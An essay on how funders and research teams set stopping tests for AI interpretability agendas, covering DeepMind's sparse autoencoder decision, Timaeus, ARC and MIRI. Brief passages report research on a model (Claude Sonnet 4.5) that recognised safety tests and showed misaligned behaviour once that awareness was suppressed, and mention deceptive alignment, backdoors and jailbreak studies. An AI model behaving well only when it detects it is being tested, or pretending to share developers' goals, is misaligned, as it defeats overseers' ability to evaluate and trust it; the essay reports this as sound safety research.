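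The autoencoders did help the researchers find flaws in the data. In an early version of the test, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers looked at the examples and found that only the harmless collection contained questions. They removed this and other accidental differences, and this helped the dense probes too. The final comparison therefore understates what the autoencoders contributed, although nobody measured by how much.

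The task was also too easy to show much difference between the methods. The dense probe scored 0.999, which left an autoencoder almost no room to do better. Smith and colleagues would have accepted a close result from a method that worked in a different way, so an autoencoder didn't have to beat the probe. But a harder task would have been more likely to reveal any advantage.

### How a bad result became a decision

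The team found the result disheartening but did not think it justified changing direction on its own. They based their decision on it and on similar problems that other projects had recently found.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues ran the largest test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary ways to build a probe and picks whichever does best on validation data. They then measured whether adding sparse autoencoders to the choices improved the results on 113 classification tasks. With plenty of data, the practitioner picked the autoencoder for 14 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Adding autoencoders brought no meaningful gain when data was scarce or one class was rare, and they did no better than ordinary probes when many labels were wrong. On eight tasks with unfamiliar test examples, ordinary probes generally did better.

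Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, summarise two other studies. Wu and colleagues found that four simpler methods, including asking a language model directly, beat the autoencoder at detecting 500 concepts. They also found that prompting and fine-tuning worked better than adjusting an autoencoder feature to make a model mention a chosen concept. Farrell and colleagues had poor results when they used autoencoders to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.

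The strength of this evidence depends on how independent these failures are. Suppose autoencoders are equally likely to transform interpretability or to be only a modest tool. A transformative tool would have a 60% chance of beating simple methods on a given task today, and a modest one would have a 20% chance. One failure then lowers the probability that autoencoders are transformative from 50% to 33%, and four independent failures lower it to 6%. If all four failures have the same cause, however, they lower it little more than one failure would.

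The tests do have something in common, as Peng and colleagues point out: in each one, somebody named a concept first and then used the autoencoder to detect, strengthen or remove it. They barely tested autoencoders' unusual ability to find concepts nobody has named. The research groups also overlapped, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, wrote the 113-task study with three others. The right figure is therefore probably well above 6%.

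The team also made an argument that doesn't depend on the failures being independent. Many researchers had spent years looking for good uses of autoencoders. If the method were a big step forward, Smith and colleagues argued, somebody should have found more cases where it clearly beat simple alternatives. The existing successes were mostly narrow, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a notation for text patterns. This reasoning is fair for a popular method but would be poor against a minority agenda, where a lack of successes may mean only that few people have looked.

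The DeepMind researchers set the standard, ran the test and made the decision themselves. They did not publish in advance a score at which they would stop, so the comparison was only loosely a kill criterion. They acted on a result they had hoped not to get, whereas executives in the product-withdrawal experiment tended to ignore stopping rules they had set themselves. It probably helped that the researchers could move to other interpretability projects without losing their jobs or disbanding the team.

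### The terms of stopping and return

DeepMind's team gave up fundamental research on improving sparse autoencoders, "at least for the short term". It kept them as a tool for investigating strange behaviour in models and faults in data, and still thought it worthwhile for others to improve them. The decision was narrower than the reaction to it suggested. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, the researcher agarriga calls the announcement the apparent turning point for the field.

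The team said it might return to sparse autoencoders if it found a particularly important and tractable direction, or if somebody made significant progress on the method's core problems. One such problem is absorption, where, for example, a feature for dogs may not activate when the text mentions a poodle because a separate poodle feature activates instead. An inactive dog feature therefore doesn't prove that the text doesn't mention dogs. Autoencoders also miss some concepts, and a feature's weak activations are often hard to interpret.

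Outside researchers can see from these conditions what kind of progress would matter, but the conditions have no threshold or date, and nobody is assigned to judge whether they have been met. The team already saw substantial progress on absorption in March 2025 from Matryoshka, a training method that teaches an autoencoder broad and narrow features together. Without a threshold, nobody can say whether that progress came close to meeting the condition.

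DeepMind could have used the experiment to set a clearer condition for reconsidering, such as a sparse probe scoring within 0.01 of the dense probe on the same 3,850 requests. Outsiders could not have rerun this test exactly, because some of the requests came from an internal collection, but the team could easily have done so whenever a better autoencoder appeared. A pass would justify another look at the method but not a return to full funding, because it would show only that one known weakness was gone.

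### Was it a fair test?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used autoencoders in his own work, thought that the probing experiments did not test the main claims about autoencoders. He thought that even a perfect autoencoder, which split activations into understandable concepts and missed nothing, might not produce sparse probes that work better on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiments instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a few sensible concepts, and he found the arguments for that idea fairly weak to begin with.

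One reader of the team's report raised a related problem. Suppose the model has its own concept of harm, which agrees with the human labels 98% of the time. An autoencoder that found this concept exactly would score lower on those labels than a probe trained on them, even though the autoencoder had revealed more about the model. The reader suggested predicting the model's behavior instead, such as whether it will refuse a request, because the model's own concepts should matter more there.

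Nanda replied to Marks that the probing result was only one of his reasons for changing his mind. He also cited the failures on other tasks, the method's known faults and the difficulty of finding good uses for it. He still counted the loss against autoencoders because safety researchers care about detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a slightly lower score, but a large gap suggested that the autoencoders had not found the right concepts. He agreed that the team could have chosen better tasks and asked for suggestions.

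The objection is right about what the experiment can prove. Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become unsure whether even an ideal autoencoder should beat a dense probe on unfamiliar data. Their possible explanations for the failure included that harmful intent is not a simple combination of a few concepts, and that it is one but their autoencoders had learned it badly. Only the second problem is clearly fixable. But Nanda's reply is a good answer to what a team should work on over the next year. A method can describe a model's concepts faithfully and still not merit much more work if methods that take less effort give most of the useful results.

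A fairer test would ask people to discover something they didn't already know. In one such exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked other teams to find it. Autoencoders helped, but Marks, who worked on the exercise, later reported that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. A discovery test should therefore compare autoencoders with a simple rival too.

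Marks also argued that when a method from outside interpretability wins, people should lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole, not just of autoencoders. Arthur Conmy of the DeepMind team replied that he had already done so.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

By December 2025 the whole team had moved in that direction. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a problem expected later.

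The team later thought it would have made much faster progress on autoencoders if it had measured its work with proxy tasks. Through much of 2024, it instead judged them by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active features. New designs kept improving this accuracy, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before the features became useful. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024. The team learned more once it compared autoencoders with other methods on actual tasks.

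The Google DeepMind team now recommends early and frequent gates. For exploratory work, it aims to get a good signal of whether an approach is working within two weeks. A researcher who has not found a task that confirms the insight by then may set one further period, but should not keep extending it. The team also suggests talking to somebody outside the project at each review. Two weeks is reasonable for experiments that take hours, but the team accepts that fields with slower feedback, such as designing new kinds of model, need longer.

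Its main example comes from the AI company Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 model showed no misaligned behaviour in its usual safety tests but had become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being tested and one about being in real use, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. Misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did not beat this method, which needed only one pair of prompts. DeepMind's researchers say that in 2024 they would have expected autoencoders to make this kind of task easier.

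However, the same Anthropic group often works in a way that doesn't fit the new rules well. In a project on how a model represents its role as an assistant, researchers spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They found a pattern of activations linked to the role, and only then devised tests for it, such as whether strengthening the pattern makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind concedes that the project might have gone nowhere if the researchers had started by looking for a task. It attributes the group's success to good judgement and early access to new models, where interesting discoveries are easier to make.

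### After the decision

On 19 December 2025 the team released a large new set of autoencoders and related tools for Gemma 3, Google's next family of open models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) describes the release as, to the company's knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total.

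Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after the team had stopped trying to improve sparse autoencoders. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain that they were responding to a surge of work by researchers who used autoencoders to study models. The team used the Matryoshka method and penalized features that are active too often, a problem it had worked on in its March report. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research on such tools remained a low priority. The team was still willing to build tools that others would use, and the release also preserved what it had learned.

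Findings from 2026 mostly support the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations from 3,200 known features so they could check which ones an autoencoder found. In the more realistic version, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%, although all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reproduce the data well but find a very poor set of features, a problem the DeepMind team had come to suspect with its old measure.

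They also built a new kind of simple rival for real models by fixing part of an autoencoder at or near random values and training only the rest. The table compares these partly random autoencoders with fully trained ones.

| Measure | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| How well people or models can interpret features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
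| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This shows that researchers can't use these scores to certify that an autoencoder has found the model's real concepts. The trained features could still be meaningful, because the partly random versions did learn a good deal.

The qualification comes from *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), which compared methods on eight text-classification tasks. Autoencoder features and raw activations both averaged 92.21. A method that searches for the best sparse description of each text, instead of computing it in a single step, scored higher than both. Part of the weakness may therefore lie in how autoencoders calculate features, rather than in the idea of describing activations with a few concepts. The tasks used familiar kinds of text, so the results don't show whether this method would have passed DeepMind's harder test.

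Other researchers are still working on autoencoders. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that conclusions about their usefulness depend heavily on the task and on the strength of the rival method. Anthropic was still developing a new version in June 2026, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls autoencoders a valuable tool. None of this contradicts the DeepMind team's claim that autoencoders are good for discovery but did not justify the amount of work the field was putting into them. If anyone proves that claim wrong, it will be because other groups kept working on the method.

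### A simple rival as a kill criterion

DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with a linear probe gave a clear answer about whether the autoencoders' features were useful. Its earlier measure, reconstruction error, could not, because that error can fall every year whether or not the features are useful. Once a linear probe has done the same job, the researchers have to explain what their method adds.

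In the stopping rule, p·λ·V > c, a strong rival can lower V as well as p. If a simple probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly, a better autoencoder would add little on that task even if it worked as hoped. ARIA stopped its machine learning grant for a similar reason, though in that case the rival had not yet arrived.

A funder using this kind of criterion must make sure the rival method is strong. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results repeatedly fooled the team behind the 113-task study at first. Each time the team worked harder on the simple method, the autoencoder's advantage disappeared, even though they had wanted autoencoders to do better. Somebody with no stake in the agenda should therefore build the rival method. Before the work begins, the funder should also agree on how large a gap would count as failure and on several tasks, including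 at least one of the kind the new method was designed for.

### Can theory be useful today?

It was reasonable to expect sparse autoencoders to do something new today because they already ran on current models. A theory of agents may have nothing to run yet. Suppose a theory has a 20% chance of being viable, and a theory that isn't viable never helps with a practical task. If a viable theory had a 60% chance of helping today, a failure would lower the probability that the theory is viable from 20% to 9%. If a viable theory had only a 5% chance of helping today, a failure would lower that probability to 19%, so the funder would learn almost nothing.

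Google DeepMind would judge even ambitious reverse-engineering, not just autoencoders, by its results on tasks. Even a prediction counts as a task if an experiment could prove it wrong and the researchers don't state it only in the terms of their own theory. Where no good task exists yet, the team usually prefers to wait until AI models improve. That advice suits experimenters, who can start quickly once the right model appears, much better than it suits theorists. If the theoretical groundwork takes ten years, waiting for a good test may mean starting too late.

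The team also wants its work to be useful within about ten years. This deadline is part of its case against slow research, but it isn't evidence against any particular theory.

One critic, commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, argued that demanding a path to impact steers people away from important science. The critic said Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. The team accepts that undirected research may produce more of the biggest breakthroughs and wants some of the field to pursue it, but thinks too many researchers already do because they enjoy it.

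The historical examples are weaker than they look, because nobody remembers the curious people whose ideas led nowhere. But Newton's case suggests a fairer test for theory. His mechanics had few practical uses at first, but it explained the motions of the planets and the tides with the same few laws, which no rival theory could do. A funder can require that a theory of agents beat the simplest existing theory on a question both sides already consider important, even if nobody can use the answer yet. For a theory about the neural networks people train today, such as developmental interpretability, the funder can require more, because researchers can check its predictions on real models.

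## Two agendas that set their own tests

In July 2023 a group of researchers proposed to study how neural networks change during training. They gave themselves six months to find out whether the idea was viable and listed four ways it could fail. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group, adopted a clear test of its own work only in 2025, but a computer can score that test. Neither group named a result that would lead it to give up its agenda.

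### Sudden changes during training

Most interpretability research examines a network after training has fixed its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying the network's structure as it forms during training. It planned to organise this work around phase transitions, in which a network switches fairly suddenly from one way of computing to another. Its examples included the formation of induction heads, parts of a language model that continue repeated text. If the name Ada Lovelace appeared earlier and the model has just read "Ada", an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Lovelace".

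The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a field that Sumio Watanabe founded. It describes an ideal learner that holds a probability for every possible setting of the weights and updates all of them as data arrive. After n examples, this learner favours the region of settings with the lowest value of roughly

n·L + k·ln n

where L is the region's average error and k, its learning coefficient, measures its complexity. Suppose a simple solution has L = 0.11 and k = 10, and a more accurate one has L = 0.10 and k = 50. The learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 43,000 examples. Within a few hundred examples of that point, nearly all of its belief moves to the accurate one.

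Ordinary training follows a single setting of the weights and keeps no such probabilities. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of the sudden changes people had noticed in training were still phase transitions in the theory's sense, because the same landscape of errors shapes both. They made testing this an immediate priority.

If they were right, developers might catch dangerous structure as it forms and stop training. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the proposal understated this point. Between transitions, a network changes slowly enough for people to watch it and extrapolate, so they most need a warning about the sudden changes.

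### Six months to "confirm" the idea

In the first phase the researchers planned to build a library of examples. They would finish analysing induction heads and a toy model that stores more concepts than it has neurons, then study various networks whose final structure they already knew. In each, they would look for transitions, work out which weights were changing, and compare their findings with the finished network. They launched an organisation, Timaeus, in October 2023 with an initial budget of $145,000.

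The agenda could fail, Hoogland and colleagues wrote, if transitions turned out to be:

- too infrequent, so that most important structure forms gradually
- too frequent, so that studying them simplifies nothing
- too large, so that each one involves most of the network
- too isolated, so that nobody can combine the pieces into an account of the whole

This list is unusually useful because each of its four items describes something researchers could observe, but none includes a number. According to the funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back projects in public, six months would yield enough evidence to "confirm" that the agenda was viable.

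Hoogland and colleagues had already cited five papers with examples of such transitions, so they were likely to find more whether or not the agenda was viable. If researchers would find them 95% of the time with a viable agenda and 80% of the time with a hopeless one, finding them raises the probability that the agenda is viable from 50% to only 54%.

The funder would have learned much more from a count of the known structures that formed during detected transitions. Suppose those transitions took up 20% of training and the researchers had 20 known structures to look for. About four would form during transitions by chance. If twelve did, that would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, since chance would produce twelve or more only about once in 10,000 tries.

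### Sharp transitions become stages

In February 2024 Timaeus announced that it had validated the agenda's basic premises. In the toy model, the learning coefficient detected transitions that seemed to match the theory. The researchers could estimate the coefficient accurately in networks of up to 100 million parameters, but only in deep linear networks, which lack the non-linear steps that make ordinary networks powerful. They also found previously hidden changes in a language model with 3 million parameters and in a network with 50,000.

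These hidden changes were not necessarily fast, so Timaeus began to call them "developmental stages". Timaeus said in a later funding request, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp* (2024), that its first project had succeeded, although larger models did not go through the sharp transitions that smaller ones did.

The new name has a good defence. Singular learning theory defines a transition by how belief shifts as data accumulate, and the shift can take many training steps. The researchers found the stages by looking for changes that the theory had led them to expect, which is a real success for the theory. In some stages the model's error hardly moved, so anyone watching only the error would have missed them.

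But the new name also removed one way the agenda could fail, which was that transitions might be too infrequent. If successive stages cover the whole of training, every structure forms during one of them. Wentworth's argument also applies less well to slow changes, though a slow change that nobody notices may be just as dangerous.

The evidence on the other three failures is mixed. The small language model went through five stages, which is not too many. Timaeus later followed individual attention heads, components that move information between words, as they took on separate roles such as matching brackets, so at least some changes can be traced to particular parts of a network. It is much less clear whether anyone can combine the pieces. In February 2024 Timaeus expected to have some idea by mid-year of whether it could discover a network's circuits automatically, and in early 2025 it was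 still predicting new techniques for this within the year.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the learning-theoretic agenda, reviewed the 2023 proposal after Timaeus had claimed validation. Kosoy called it one of the most interesting agendas in alignment but doubted that phase transitions belonged at its centre. Kosoy thought it mattered more that the theory might explain how networks generalise to inputs they have never seen, whether or not transitions are common. Kosoy also noted that nobody had connected the ideal learner, which is impossible to compute in practice, with the gradient descent that developers use, or explained what is special about the network designs that work best. The first gap is close to the conjecture the founders had wanted to test straight away.

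Timaeus moved in the direction Kosoy preferred. By early 2025 it said it aimed to understand how training data give rise to a model's behaviour. It was developing susceptibilities, which measure how a model responds to small changes in its data, and had applied its methods to models with billions of parameters. It still called the developmental perspective central, but pointed out that people could use singular learning theory for interpretability without it.

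So Timaeus tested part of its original hypothesis and then stopped pursuing the rest. It showed that small networks learn in stages that the theory can detect. In its updates, it gave no figure for the share of important structure that forms at transitions, and its newer work no longer depended on one. A funder should record the first question as unanswered, as with any changed goal.

### Who judged the gate

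Timaeus judged its own results. When it applied to Manifund again in 2024, Adam Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, praised the team's work but wrote that he had not evaluated the research in depth and did not understand singular learning theory well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. He had seen elegant theories of neural networks explain very little before, but he expected Timaeus to notice and move on if this one was a dead end. Gleave disclosed that he informally advised the group and that its founder worked in FAR.AI's shared office. As with MIRI in 2016, few people could judge the theory, and those who could often had ties to the work.

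Timaeus asked for $670,000 for four projects in that round and received $80,680. Jesse Hoogland's closing report of August 2026 describes what happened to each project. Timaeus did not build its planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, though other researchers succeeded with a similar project. It also did not do its planned study of jailbreaks. It did not publish its study of whether models had memorised their tests, partly because others had taken up the main ideas, but it used some of the rest in another paper. The work on deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals, led to a position paper and further research. Funders rarely receive such a frank account, although this one came more than a year after the funded work had stopped.

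### Predicting a network without running it

ARC wants to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. Developers could build a detector that flags catastrophic outputs and run the model on many random inputs, but if the event is rare enough, they will never see it. *Competing with sampling* (ARC, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. The chance of all three is 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew how the detector worked could estimate the probability of each condition separately and multiply the three, which would take about 3 million runs.

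Real networks have much more complicated structure. ARC therefore wants a program to find an explanation of the network during training and write it in a formal language. Another program would then turn the explanation into predictions. The explanation might be as large as the network, and no human would need to understand it. ARC calls the arguments behind such predictions heuristic because they give good estimates without proving them. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that this agenda has between one and ten full-time staff.

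For years ARC had trouble saying when it had explained something. According to David Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, ARC first tried to make the idea of an explanation concrete through two applications: estimating the probability of rare outputs, and noticing when a model's good behaviour has an unusual cause. But ARC admits that it still had no benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough.

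In 2025 it adopted one, the matching sampling principle. If somebody runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by N. ARC's method has to do at least as well with about the same amount of computing:

(estimate − true average)² ≤ variance / N

It also has to be "mechanistic", which means it works from the network's structure without assuming that unseen cases resemble observed ones.

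ARC noticed that in its first version, the explanation could contain the right answer and the program could copy it. ARC closed this loophole by splitting the input into two parts. The program now has to estimate the average over the second part for a random choice of the first, and the explanation is too short to list the answers for every choice.

### A small network by hand

A network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, illustrates the method. The inputs are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes h₁ = max(x₁, 0) and h₂ = max(x₂, 0), and the output is max(h₁ − h₂, 0). The task is to find the average output.

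ARC's method, cumulant propagation, passes a summary of the distribution through the network layer by layer. Here h₁ and h₂ each have variance 0.341, so h₁ − h₂ has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If the difference were normally distributed, the average output would be

√0.682 / √(2π) = 0.329

The true average is 0.282, so this estimate is 17% too high, because h₁ − h₂ takes values near zero, and very large ones, more often than a normal variable would. Cumulants are a series of statistics that begins with the mean and variance, and the fourth captures this difference in shape. Including the fourth cumulant lowers the estimate to 0.313, which is still 11% too high. A few hundred random samples would give an equally accurate estimate.

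If the first layer has 256 neurons, each with its own input, and the output neuron adds half of them and subtracts the rest, the sum is very nearly normal because it has so many independent terms. The simple estimate is then wrong by only about 0.04%, and sampling would need about 14 million runs to match that. Real networks are harder because every neuron receives every input and the neurons become correlated, so ARC also has to track how they vary together.

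### What ARC has achieved

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports algorithms that beat sampling on plain networks with random weights. For a network with n neurons in each layer, the best algorithm is about n times as fast as sampling at the same accuracy, if the depth is fixed and n is large enough. In tests with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic that sampling did.

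ARC's estimates were even better for rare events. Using the computation needed to draw N samples, ARC sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. N samples would usually include no such event.

ARC introduced cumulant propagation in 2022 but worked out the details that made it accurate only after adopting the sampling goal, which it credits for the discovery. This is fairly good evidence that a clear milestone can improve theoretical work as well as measure it.

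The result has large gaps. The theorem in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) covers the average over random weights as the width grows without limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular network. The method breaks down as networks get deeper, and it is often slower than sampling on real hardware because ARC has not tried to optimise it. Most importantly, it relies on random weights, while deployed networks have trained ones. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. The next step would be updating the explanation each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

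### A former researcher's doubts

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, explained why he had become very sceptical of the agenda after about fifteen months as a researcher at ARC. A model that reads "Barack" will predict "Obama" because the two words occur together in its training data. Nothing inside the model explains why they occur together, so ARC has to accept some regularities as brute facts. But if it also accepts "the model behaves well when asked" as a brute fact, ARC can't use the explanation to detect a model that is only pretending. ARC had no rule for deciding which facts to accept as brute, and Matolcsi noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until somebody had solved this one.

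An automatic search for explanations might also waste effort. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A search that rewards deeper explanations could use its whole budget deriving a theory of gravity and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

Soon after he arrived, Matolcsi had volunteered to write up ARC's plans. He put it off for more than a year because he never felt he could describe them to the satisfaction of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, the colleagues with the most complete picture of the agenda. If a full-time colleague found the plans so difficult to describe, an outside reviewer would have had little chance of recognising progress.

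One ARC researcher replied that a working theory of heuristic arguments for neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if the larger plan failed. After more thought, the researcher conceded that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the problem of brute facts, because any model that matters will have learned from real data.

A second, bolder reply came in 2026 from someone who had just returned to ARC. The group now thinks it should explain everything that happens in a purely computational setting. In 2025 it might have accepted the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Now it wants to use a chess program's structure to predict how much losing the queen lowers the program's chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing out games. Only facts about the outside world would remain unexplained, and ARC would look for the simplest set of them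 that accounts for the model's behaviour. "Obama follows Barack" is simple enough to qualify, but "This model always behaves well" is not, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

This gives ARC a much clearer test than it had in 2025. It is also more demanding, because ARC must now explain everything a trained network has learned before it can use the test, and it has no general method for that yet. Matolcsi answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to judge.

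### The two tests compared

| | Developmental interpretability (2023) | Sampling challenge (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Enough" structure forms in phase transitions | At least as accurate as sampling for the same computing |
| Time limit | Six months | None |
| Who can score a result | People who know the theory | Anyone with the code |
| Easiest part to redefine | What counts as a transition | Which networks to try, and what counts as mechanistic |
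| Networks studied so far | Small trained ones, then larger ones | Mostly untrained ones |

ARC's test is much clearer, and the group has turned it into a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes. ARC lets entrants use any method, including sampling, so the judges can compare scores without deciding what "mechanistic" means. ARC strongly expects the best entries to avoid sampling altogether. If a method based on sampling kept winning, that would be evidence against the belief behind the agenda.

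The principle itself, that a suitable method exists for every kind of network, is harder to refute because failing to find a method doesn't prove that none exists. After a failure, ARC could reasonably turn to another kind of network, much as Timaeus turned to another kind of transition.

ARC also gained clarity by moving further from its goal. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team left its earlier work on rare outputs for theory about simpler models. The random networks in that theory have none of the learned structure that makes a model useful or dangerous. Timaeus worked on trained networks from the beginning, so a funder could learn something about the systems that matter from each positive result, however loosely defined.

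ARC has named several intermediate steps. In 2025 it had made substantial progress on two-layer networks in which training changes only the second layer, but had no full solution. It has also said that explaining the AlgZoo models, a collection of tiny trained networks, would be a huge milestone. One of these models has 432 parameters. A commenter replied that they had already computed its accuracy exactly from its weights with their own tool, kept in a private repository. ARC can't settle whether such a claim meets its milestone until it writes down what counts as an explanation.

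*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) comes close to supplying the missing time limit. Christiano, who had just become ARC's executive director again, puts the chance that it achieves its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks it very likely that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but gives less than even odds that finding one is about as easy as training the network. If ARC is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant probability that it will know within 6 to 12 months, or between early and mid-2027. ARC is also prepared to give up any method that doesn't scale as well as training does, which is a kill criterion for methods but not for the agenda.

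Suppose a viable agenda would have a 70% chance of explaining a small trained network within the year, and one that will ultimately fail would have a 20% chance. Explaining the network would then raise Christiano's 10% to 28%, and failing to explain it would lower it to 4%. A funder who agreed with these numbers would learn a lot from either result, and could write the milestone and the date into a grant now.

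### Missing proofs and missing definitions

AI systems can now prove hard theorems, and both groups have reorganised to take advantage of this. In June 2026 researchers from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team launched Resolution, a non-profit that plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of its research. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (2026) explains that $108 million is a base grant and $52 million depends on Resolution's success in hiring and its need for computing power. The $52 million is subject to a stage gate, but the gate tests how fast Resolution grows, and the announcement names no research result that Resolution must achieve to receive the money.

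ARC is hiring someone to lead its automation and encourages contestants to use language models as much as they like. *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32* (Henry, 2026) describes one contest entry, an algorithm for deep networks, where ARC's own method is weakest. Anthropic's model Claude proposed experiments, wrote the code and drafted the report, while Henry directed the research and reviewed the results. Work like this suits AI because the contest scores every attempt automatically.

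Resolution's founders were more cautious about the rest of theory. They said that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models still lacked the best human researchers' judgement about which theorems are worth proving. They also warned that some mistakes in work that relies on such judgement are very hard to catch.

An example from ARC separates the two kinds of difficulty. Mike Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, scores every whole number up to 2³⁰ as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if odd, and asks for the average score. Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and the scores sum to 40. Sampling gives an estimate of 40/1,000, or 0.04. Winer's mechanistic estimator sets the sum of the unchecked scores to zero by default, so its estimate is 40/2³⁰, which is almost exactly zero.

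The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, would support that presumption, because it implies that the scores cancel nearly as well as coin tosses would. Mathematicians have had an exact statement of it for more than a century, so this step needs a proof rather than a definition. AI can help with problems of that kind. Resolution's founders cite the Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, which frontier models had recently refuted.

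A theorem prover cannot fill ARC's other gaps in the same way. Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic" and that nobody has stated a precise conjecture about detecting unusual causes. In other work, ARC tried to formalise the idea that a good estimator's errors should be unpredictable, but it rejected its own candidate definition after running into obstacles on two test problems and left the right definition open. Developmental interpretability has a similar gap. Its founders asked in 2023 what mathematical theory would describe the structures that form in training.

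A funder can find out which kind of stall a group is in by asking it to write its main open problem in a form that a proof checker could accept. If the group can do this, the funder can pay for a fixed amount of AI effort on the problem and review the results. If it can't, it needs better definitions, and faster proofs will help only indirectly, by making it easier to test a definition by working out its consequences. ARC needed two problems to rule out its candidate, and with an AI prover it could test many more candidates in the same way.

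If AI can prove theorems quickly, a year without results is also stronger evidence against a theory. Suppose a viable theory needs a definition and then a proof, and each takes four years on average. Four years without a result would lower the probability that the theory is viable from 20% to 16%. If AI supplies the proof almost as soon as somebody finds the definition, the same four years would lower it to 8%. The expected wait for a result from a viable theory falls from eight years to four, and further progress in theorem proving can't shorten it any more.

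## Closing a programme without losing its ideas

A funder can be right to stop an agenda that would eventually have worked. MIRI ended Agent Foundations mainly for lack of time, so somebody may want to return to its questions if AI makes proofs much quicker to produce. That person would need the results, an account of which attempts failed and why, the software and data, and ideally someone who can explain them.

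Published papers usually survive without anyone's help. Whether unpublished work survives depends on what the group does in its last months, when most members are looking for other jobs.

### What MIRI left behind

MIRI published little more than the broad aims of its 2017 programme. An outsider could start a new project with the same aims but could hardly resume MIRI's, because they wouldn't know which designs the team had built or where it got stuck.

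A list of failed attempts can save a successor a lot of time. Suppose ten designs look equally promising, exactly one works, and the first team tried six of the others without success. A successor who doesn't know which six needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the one that works. With the list, the average falls to 2.5. At six months per attempt, the list saves a year and a half on average.

This assumes that the six designs really don't work. If the team built a good design badly, which Soares could not rule out for MIRI's project, a bare list would lead the successor to skip that design. The record therefore has to explain how far the team got with each design and what stopped them.

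Secrecy makes such a record harder to share, but the reasons for secrecy can weaken. Some of MIRI's notes may be harmless now that developers have made rapid progress by other methods. A funder could ask a secretive group to leave its notes with a trusted custodian and set a date for deciding whether to publish them.

Agent Foundations left much more for outsiders to use, including two ideas that anyone who knows the mathematics can take up without asking MIRI. One is Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which, as MIRI explains, offer a new way to describe an agent. Garrabrant derives the boundary between agent and environment from how someone chooses to divide up a situation, whereas the usual model starts with an agent and an environment that exchange information through a fixed channel. The other is Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with a reasoner whose hypotheses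 may not include the truth.

Even so, some of the agenda existed only in private notes and conversations, as Abram Demski's experience after the closure shows.

### Demski after the closure

*MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) announced that the team would continue as independent researchers. In August, Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no funding yet. He had set up a page where readers could support him directly, and was mostly taking a break from worrying about money so he could think about research again.

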